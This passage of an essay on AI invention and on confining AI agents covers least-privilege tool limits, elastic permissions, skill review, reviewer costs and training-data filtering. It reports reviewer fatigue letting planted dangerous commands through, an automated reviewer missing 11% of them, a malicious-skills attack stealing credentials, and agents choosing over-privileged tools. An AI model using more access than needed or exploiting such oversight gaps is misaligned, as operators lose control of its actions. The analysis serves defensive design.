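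If Weitzman is right, generating more ideas would add little to growth in fields where testing limits progress. Drugs must be tested in people, and computation cannot replace all of those trials. In mathematics, computation alone can be enough to check a proof, so AI systems can both generate candidate proofs and test them. This may be one reason the clearest cases of invention by AI come from mathematics.

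### New methods devised by AI

In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results found by AI, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture is roughly that, for a type of problem in which many constraints must hold at once, finding even a poor approximate solution can be extremely hard, as Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains.

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quotes her first reaction, which was that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". Such a code is a way of writing information with enough redundancy that testing a few symbols can detect errors. Moshkovitz said the new code was neither the "long code" nor the "short code", two constructions specialists already knew.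 It therefore counts as a new method, although researchers already had other codes for the job it does in the proof.

*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a second case. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published an algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, which is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, and unlike an earlier algorithm with that property, it makes no random choices. The three researchers wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically by GPT-6.2 Astra. They then verified and simplified the work.

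Theorists had looked for such an algorithm for decades, but its direct commercial value may be small. The best previous algorithm without random choices was nearly as fast, so few users would notice the difference. As with patents, a method's novelty poorly predicts how much anyone would pay for it.

AI-made proofs can also combine new steps with old techniques. On the same day in November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a long-standing conjecture about which algebraic formulas are hard to compute. Aaronson's early reading is that both proofs compress the problem in a highly nontrivial way and then finish with diagonalization, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book". Diagonalization builds an object that differs from every entry in a list, and mathematicians have used it since the nineteenth century. Comparing only the final steps would make the proofs look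 like recombination and miss the compression, which would probably look like a new method.

*The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, and that the models produced 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. The mathematics was new, but Lean's language and checker already existed.

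These discoveries show that current AI can produce new methods, so the low share of novel work in usage logs reflects what people ask for rather than a limit on what AI can do. Most people ask AI to write emails or fix bugs because that is the work they have, and a new method would rarely improve it.

It is less clear how far this ability extends. All of these problems were precisely stated, and a computer could check at least some of the answers. A list of 372 successes doesn't show how many problems the models attempted or how many resources went into the failures. In fields where each attempt needs a laboratory experiment, an AI system may generate good ideas much faster than anyone can test them.

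Even in mathematics, checking a proof is only part of the processing that Weitzman describes. When OpenAI released its results, Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without help from AI. Lean can certify that a theorem is true, but someone still has to extract the new code from the proof and recognise where else it would be useful.

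### How inventions become primitives

Inventors need to devise a method only once, and then anyone who knows about it can use it as a component. Youn and colleagues quote Arthur and Polak, who write that new technologies become "building blocks" for further ones. The patent records also show that these blocks stay in use for a long time. Most of the codes first appeared in the nineteenth century, but 89% of all codes were used in patents applied for after 2000.

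The spanning-tree algorithm could become a reusable primitive in the same way. Once a programmer adds it to a standard library, an agent planning a cable network can run it with a single function call. The agent is then only combining existing primitives, even though its work depends on an idea that did not exist before November 2026.

Suppose a firm pays $200,000 for a new scheduling method, and other firms then use it for a million jobs, saving $5 on each. Only about one task in a million required invention, but the method saved $5 million, all on jobs that an analyst would classify as composition. Weighting tasks by price would understate the invention's value, because it would count the invention as $200,000.

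Both sides of the argument are right about this example, because they are answering different questions. Those who think existing primitives are enough are asking how much of today's work can be done with existing methods, and an agent with the method could do all of the million jobs without inventing anything. Those who think novelty matters more are asking how much less future work would be worth if invention stopped. The savings would not exist without the invention, and past inventions lie behind nearly all routine work.

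The answer to the second question depends on how long invention stops. Weitzman's model suggests that a large stock of ideas could supply useful combinations for a long time. In Teng's model, subsidies for new ingredients speed up growth only temporarily, while subsidies for recombination raise it permanently. So an economy could probably go some years without new building blocks before the loss became severe. Neither model shows how many years, and an industry could suffer much sooner if it depended on a missing instrument or treatment.

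AI could also change how often people choose to invent new methods. A firm with an unusual scheduling problem normally uses a standard algorithm, because a year of a researcher's time would cost more than a better algorithm would save. If an AI system could devise a suitable method for a few hundred dollars, the firm might pay for one. The share of work that uses new methods would then rise, even though the firm could still have used the standard algorithm.

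## What the evidence implies for confining agents to approved primitives

New methods may become more common as AI makes them easier to devise, but an agent can usually carry them out with operations it already has. An operator who confines agents to approved primitives will therefore mainly face requests for new effects and new routines. The burden depends on how often those requests come and how carefully someone reviews them.

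### The argument for confinement

The argument has five steps, the last of which is its conclusion:

1. Most of the valuable work that agents could do only combines existing primitives.
2. An agent confined to a reviewed toolset can therefore do most of that work.
3. The remaining work produces few enough requests for new primitives that people can review them.
4. A confined agent can do much less harm than an unconfined one.
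5. Confinement therefore makes agents much safer and sacrifices little value.

Fairly good evidence supports the claim that most office and software work combines existing primitives. Freelancers completed every project in the Remote Labor Index, evidently with ordinary software, and agents' pull requests mostly used libraries their projects already had. The evidence is weaker for work that involves live services, clients or physical objects, because the benchmarks leave most of it out.

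Even if most valuable work only combines existing primitives, an agent confined to an approved list may not be able to do most of it, because the list may omit some of those primitives. The agent can't finish a job if the list lacks even one primitive the job needs. Suppose the list includes 98% of the primitives that jobs call for, and each job needs ten different ones. If the gaps fall at random, the agent can finish only about 82% of jobs. Real gaps probably cluster in certain kinds of job, which would leave more of the others unaffected, but the percentage of primitives on the list is still likely to overstate the percentage of jobs the agent can finish.

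A need for new methods makes little difference to the argument, because restricting an agent's tools does little to stop it from devising them.

Whether people can handle the requests, and whether confinement prevents much harm, depends on how the operator confines the agent.

### Limiting effects by least privilege

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, lists eight principles for designing secure systems. The best known is least privilege, which gives every program and user only the privileges their job requires. Two others help enforce it by requiring the system to refuse anything not explicitly permitted and to check every access. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred refusal as the default because people soon notice when a system wrongly refuses them access, while a permission granted by mistake can go unnoticed for years.

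In the invoice example, least privilege would let the agent read the invoices and the records of one bank account, and write to one ledger. It couldn't make payments and wouldn't need to, because matching invoices doesn't involve paying them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes finer limits on when an agent may call a tool, which inputs the tool accepts, how much data it returns and how much authority a helper agent receives. For instance, the bank tool could return dates and amounts but leave out other customers' names.

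Most systems have many more permissions than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a security vendor's finding that accounts on cloud services used only 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more privileges than they needed. These figures show how much access an operator could remove for any one task, but a general agent may need different permissions for its next task.

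Parkinson and colleagues illustrate this with a coding assistant connected to GitHub. One common kind of access token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can reach. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs two read-only tools. A narrow token would be enough for that task, but the user's next request might be to fix a failing build, which requires permission to write code.

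*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) attributes the difficulty of restricting agents to the generality of language models. A developer can work out what an ordinary program needs because the program does one thing, whereas a model can compute many different functions. Agents that operate a computer through its screen are even harder to restrict because a mouse click can do almost anything, depending on where it lands.

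Operators can't rely on agents to choose the least powerful tool. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested 11 agents in 544 scenarios, and six chose a more privileged tool than they needed in over 30% of cases, according to Parkinson and colleagues. Instructions and further training may improve those choices, but neither enforces a limit. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) instead treats every tool an agent can see as authority the agent holds, and its method reveals high-risk tools only when the task requires them.

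Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, a compromise between a fixed list and broad access. An agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can borrow others for a limited time, up to a maximum its owner has set. Borrowing draws on a budget that refills gradually. In their example, read permission has a weight of 1, write permission 3, and permission to change settings or other people's access 9.

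The price also rises as a session approaches a forbidden combination, such as untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to change things outside the session. It is 1.5 times the basic price for a session with one of these properties and three times the basic price for a session with two. The system never grants the third. Returning a permission doesn't reset the count, because the agent may still remember what it read.

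If agents keep borrowing the same permission for legitimate work, the owner can add it to the baseline, making one decision instead of hundreds. Parkinson and colleagues propose this design but leave open how well it would work in practice.

Any scheme that lets permissions change is harder to check. In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, an administrator who wants to know whether a certain user could read a file has to check whether the user has access now, can change the file's permissions, or can change who is allowed to change them. Similarly, a list of approved tools doesn't confine an agent that can edit the list.

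Who writes the rules also matters. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Let the Agent Do It?* that policies the participants wrote in advance blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the decisions to an automated reviewer. Specialists might write better policies, but the result counts against having each user write their own list.

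### Reviewing new routines

A new routine adds no effects, so it can have a lighter review than a new effect. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) formalises the most useful check as a rule that a skill may run only if the agent is currently allowed to use every tool the skill declares. Software can apply this rule almost instantly, so an operator could admit thousands of routines automatically and have people review only the few that ask for an additional effect.

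The rule doesn't establish that a skill works or that its instructions are honest. Badhe and colleagues note that a developer can fully check a fixed workflow before using it but can only partly check a skill. An agent interprets a skill's written instructions as it works, so the same skill can lead to different actions in different situations.

Jiang and colleagues describe ClawHavoc, an attack in which nearly 1,200 malicious skills entered a major marketplace and stole access keys, cryptocurrency wallets and browser credentials. A rule about declared tools gives little protection if the agent already has broad permissions, so admission review works best when combined with least privilege.

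Badhe and colleagues compared 19 systems that create or improve skills. Some run automated tests before saving a skill, some ask another model to judge it, and at least one has no check. Stricter review could also make agents more useful, since model-written skills lowered agents' scores in SkillsBench.

### What review costs

Suppose a firm's agents attempt 1,000 tasks a day, and a person spends 30 minutes reviewing each request for a new primitive. The total review time each day is then 500 hours multiplied by the share of tasks that need a review.

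| Share of tasks needing a review | Requests a day | Reviewer hours a day | Full-time reviewers (8 hours) | Review cost per task at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | 13 | 6.5 | 0.8 | $0.65 |
| 4% | 40 | 20 | 2.5 | $2.00 |
| 6.1% | 61 | 30.5 | 3.8 | $3.05 |
| 15% | 150 | 75 | 9.4 | $7.50 |

The 4% and 15% rows are illustrations. The other two rows use rates from Twist and Zhang's study, where 1.3% of agents' pull requests overall and 6.1% of those in C# added new outside libraries. Most of those libraries were new routines that would need less than half an hour of a person's time.

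Even the highest of these costs could be acceptable. When Wang, Shao and colleagues compared people with agents, people charged an average of $24.79 per task and one of the agents cost $2.39. If 15% of tasks needed a review, reviews would cost about three times as much as that agent, bringing the total to $9.89 per task, still well below the human price. The saving would disappear only if about 45% of tasks needed a review. These figures leave out the costs of checking the agent's finished work and waiting for a reviewer, which could easily be larger.

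Reuse can greatly reduce review time. If 120 of the 150 daily requests are for something a reviewer has already approved, only 30 need review, and the work falls from 75 hours to 15. Effect primitives should benefit most, because one approved bank connection can serve every job that uses that bank. Reuse saves no review time on routines written for a single job, and the library-learning systems described earlier hardly ever reused their routines.

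The firm may also respond to a rising need by rushing reviews instead of hiring more reviewers. Three full-time reviewers can handle 40 requests a day at 30 minutes each. With 150 requests a day and the same three reviewers, each request gets less than ten minutes.

Quick reviews can miss most dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked permission for its commands. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual, but that doesn't easily explain why the refusal rate fell during the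 session.

If one in 100 of the 150 daily requests is dangerous, reviewers as inattentive as the testers would let through six or seven dangerous requests in a five-day week. An automated reviewer that Anthropic tested on the same commands blocked 89% of them, and at that rate fewer than one a week would get through. There seems to be no comparable data for careful 30-minute reviews.

Developers who carefully review the code an agent writes don't necessarily review its actions as carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

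A firm could instead have people approve every irreversible action. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), 0.8% of almost a million tool calls appeared to be irreversible, and the agents that Wang and colleagues recorded took an average of 33.8 actions per task. At those rates, a firm running 1,000 tasks a day would have to review about 270 irreversible actions, which would take 135 hours a day at 30 minutes each. Approving a primitive once takes much less time than approving every use of it, but it gives the reviewer no chance to stop a bad use.

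### How often deployed agents ask for more access

No published study seems to report what share of deployed agents' tasks need a new permission. The closest figure comes from Anthropic, which analysed why Claude Code stops work on its own. Requests for missing credentials or access accounted for 12% of these stops, and requests for approval for another 11%. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches.

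The 12% is a share of stops, so it has to be converted to a rate per task before it can be used in the table. If Claude stopped itself 33 times per 100 tasks, about 4 of those stops would be requests for access. If it stopped itself 125 times per 100 tasks, 15 would be. Both rates are plausible, and they produce the table's two illustrative rows, so we can't tell from the data whether the firm needs two or three reviewers or more than nine.

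Many of these requests are probably also easy to grant. A user who forgot to supply a password can do so in a few seconds, and the password allows an effect the firm already uses elsewhere. But like other usage data, these figures leave out the tasks that people never give to agents.

The number of permission prompts is a poor measure of how many new primitives an agent needs, because Claude Code's manual mode asks about individual actions and one familiar primitive can produce dozens of prompts in a day. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval. This suggests that people pay more attention when they make fewer, larger decisions, which favours reviewing each new primitive once over asking about every action.

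Approvals don't reliably show what people want either. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that permission decisions depended on an action's risk and scope and on whether it fitted the task, and warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue. An operator who added every frequently approved action to the permitted list could include actions that people had approved without reading the requests.

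### Narrow services instead of general agents

An operator could also avoid giving any single agent a broad toolset. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes Comprehensive AI Services, a growing collection of AI systems that each do a limited task and together can do everything a general agent could. His main argument is that no single service needs every ability. A translation system has no use for route planning, and a developer who wants to keep running costs low will leave that ability out.

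For the invoices, one service could extract the fields, another could match them with payments and a third could write the result to the ledger. Only the third could change anything, and none of them could send an email. The firm could test each service separately and have one check another's results. Drexler also suggests limiting what information each service receives and what it keeps between jobs.

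Narrow services suit work that repeats. Drexler notes that when an unfamiliar situation requires human advice, every copy of the system can use the answer, so the cost of advice per copy falls in proportion to the number of copies. If 1,000 firms use a service, half an hour spent deciding how to treat an unusual tax form works out to about two seconds per firm. Someone still has to build the service. The fixed workflows described earlier took a team about six weeks, although AI can now do much of that work.

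This design still needs new primitives. When existing services don't cover a task, Drexler expects another service to develop the missing one. That developer service would have to be very general, and if 15% of tasks weren't covered, it could produce 150 new or extended services a day. The firm would need to review those services for much the same reasons as it would review new tools for a general agent.

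Drexler also acknowledges that there is no sharp boundary between a collection of services and an agent, that interacting services could start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and that people could use the services to do harm or to build the general agents he hopes to make unnecessary. He argues mainly against building general agents that modify themselves. His claim that these would offer "no compelling value" doesn't show that customers would give up a coding agent that can handle whatever they ask for next.

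### Limiting what a model learns

The strategies described so far restrict what an agent can use. Developers can also restrict what the underlying model knows by removing material from its training data. The flood-risk task in SkillsBench showed that a lack of knowledge can limit an agent about as much as a lack of tools.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this by trying to remove medical knowledge from models while keeping biology. They used medicine as a proxy for dangerous knowledge because the models they could train were too small to show dangerous abilities. A classifier labelled the medical tokens in the training text. The researchers then excluded those tokens from what the model learned to predict, and in a second version also replaced them with a placeholder.

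They filtered single tokens because models can learn from fragments. GPT-2, an earlier language model, picked up some French from occasional phrases in mostly English documents. Removing every document that contains such a fragment would discard a lot of harmless text, but keeping those documents would teach the model some of what the developer wanted to exclude.

After token filtering, the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one 7,000th of the computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to reducing computing power by a factor of only about 30. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in the subjects Rathi and Radford wanted to keep. The effect of token filtering also grew with model size, which is encouraging for larger models.

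Filtering seems hard to reverse by further training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) applied it to a model of 6.9 billion parameters and found that the suppression held up well against up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of training intended to restore the knowledge. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models were ten times as resistant to such training as models treated with a leading method for removing knowledge afterwards.

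Both studies used models far smaller than those behind current agents. Filtering also works only for knowledge that a developer can identify in advance, and an agent with web search may find what was left out of its training data. Filtering can't remove a method that nobody has written down yet, although a model that knows little about a field is presumably less likely to invent anything in it.

Filtering therefore complements restrictions on tools. It takes no reviewer time once the model is trained, however many tasks the agent attempts, but it does not stop an agent from deleting a database.

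### Objections and replies

One objection is that reviewing primitives separately is not enough, because permitted actions can combine into harm that none of them would cause alone. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out that permissions spread across several agents can combine too. Its remedy is to look for risky combinations of permissions before deployment, while Parkinson and colleagues would have the system refuse certain combinations during a session.

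Both remedies are easier with a small toolset. A list of 20 tools has 1,330 possible pairs and sets of three, which a team could examine in a few weeks, while a list of 100 has 166,650. These counts are too low, since order and repetition matter, but they give an operator a reason to keep the list short even if every tool on it looks harmless.

If an approved list includes a way to run code, the agent can write any program it likes, so the list doesn't limit what it can compute. The operator can still limit the effects of that code, because a program can't do anything its environment doesn't allow. For example, the operator can have the agent run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no network connection and only copies of the files it needs. However, the sandbox doesn't restrict what the agent tells the person who reads its output.

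In practice, many people don't accept the inconvenience. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands automatically. It also reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which amounts to nearly the same thing. If those two percentages refer to all users, about half had in effect approved everything the shell could reach. If they refer only to users with a rule, about a quarter had.

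The most serious practical objection to confinement is that users will press for looser limits, especially if the rare tasks that need new primitives are worth the most. A firm that earned most of its money from a few such tasks, as in the invented price list earlier, would have a strong reason to abandon confinement.

But review adds relatively little to the cost of a valuable task. Half an hour at $100 an hour adds $50, which is 0.5% of the cost of a $10,000 task but would more than double the cost of a $40 one. As long as a reviewer is available quickly, high-value work should create less pressure to loosen the limits than many cheap tasks with small, unusual needs.

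The available data on how users loosen permissions are consistent with this. The share of users with automatic approval rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, and 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The approval rules mostly cover ordinary programming commands, so users more likely add them for convenience than to allow rare and valuable work. In Anthropic's earlier data, people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people who had reached 750 did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often (in 9% of turns, compared with 5%), so some of them had switched from approving actions beforehand to supervising Claude as it worked.

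Users accept some limits. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant agents more autonomy, in over half of the responses they wanted agents whose actions were bounded, observable or reversible. Limits that people rarely notice may stay in place longer than frequent requests for approval.

Anthropic responded to the loosening by replacing most approval requests with an automated reviewer, which became the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. It judges each action in context and ignores users' broadest approval rules. Garner Health, one of the companies that adopted it for all staff, no longer depends on manually maintained lists of approved commands. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant approval requests don't make people behave safely, but points out that the automated reviewer missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test.

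Automated review moves away from strict confinement, because a reviewer can misjudge any action, whereas an agent with no payment tool can't make a payment however persuasive its reasons. The two work well together if the operator gives the agent no way to take actions the work never needs and uses automated review for the rest.

### Which strategies stay affordable

The best strategy depends on which kind of primitive the work needs and how often. In the table, "low need" means that around 4% of tasks need such a primitive, and "high need" means that 15% or more do.

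| Kind of new primitive | Need | Strategy that stays affordable | What it still fails to limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect primitive | Low | Least privilege, with a person reviewing each new effect | Harmful uses and combinations of approved effects |
| Effect primitive | High | Least privilege with temporary permissions inside limits set in advance, and human review only for the riskiest effects | Anything harmful that the agent can do within those limits |
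| Routine | Low | Human review of each routine before agents can reuse it, or narrow services built from reviewed routines | Programs the agent writes for a single job and never saves |
| Routine | High | Automatic checks that a routine uses only permitted tools, with human review for a sample and for skills from outside | Misleading instructions and harmful uses of permitted tools |
| New method | Low | Narrow services that follow known methods, with training-data filtering for dangerous subjects | Harm done with familiar methods |
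| New method | High | Least privilege for effects, with training-data filtering for dangerous subjects | What the agent discovers, and what people do with it |
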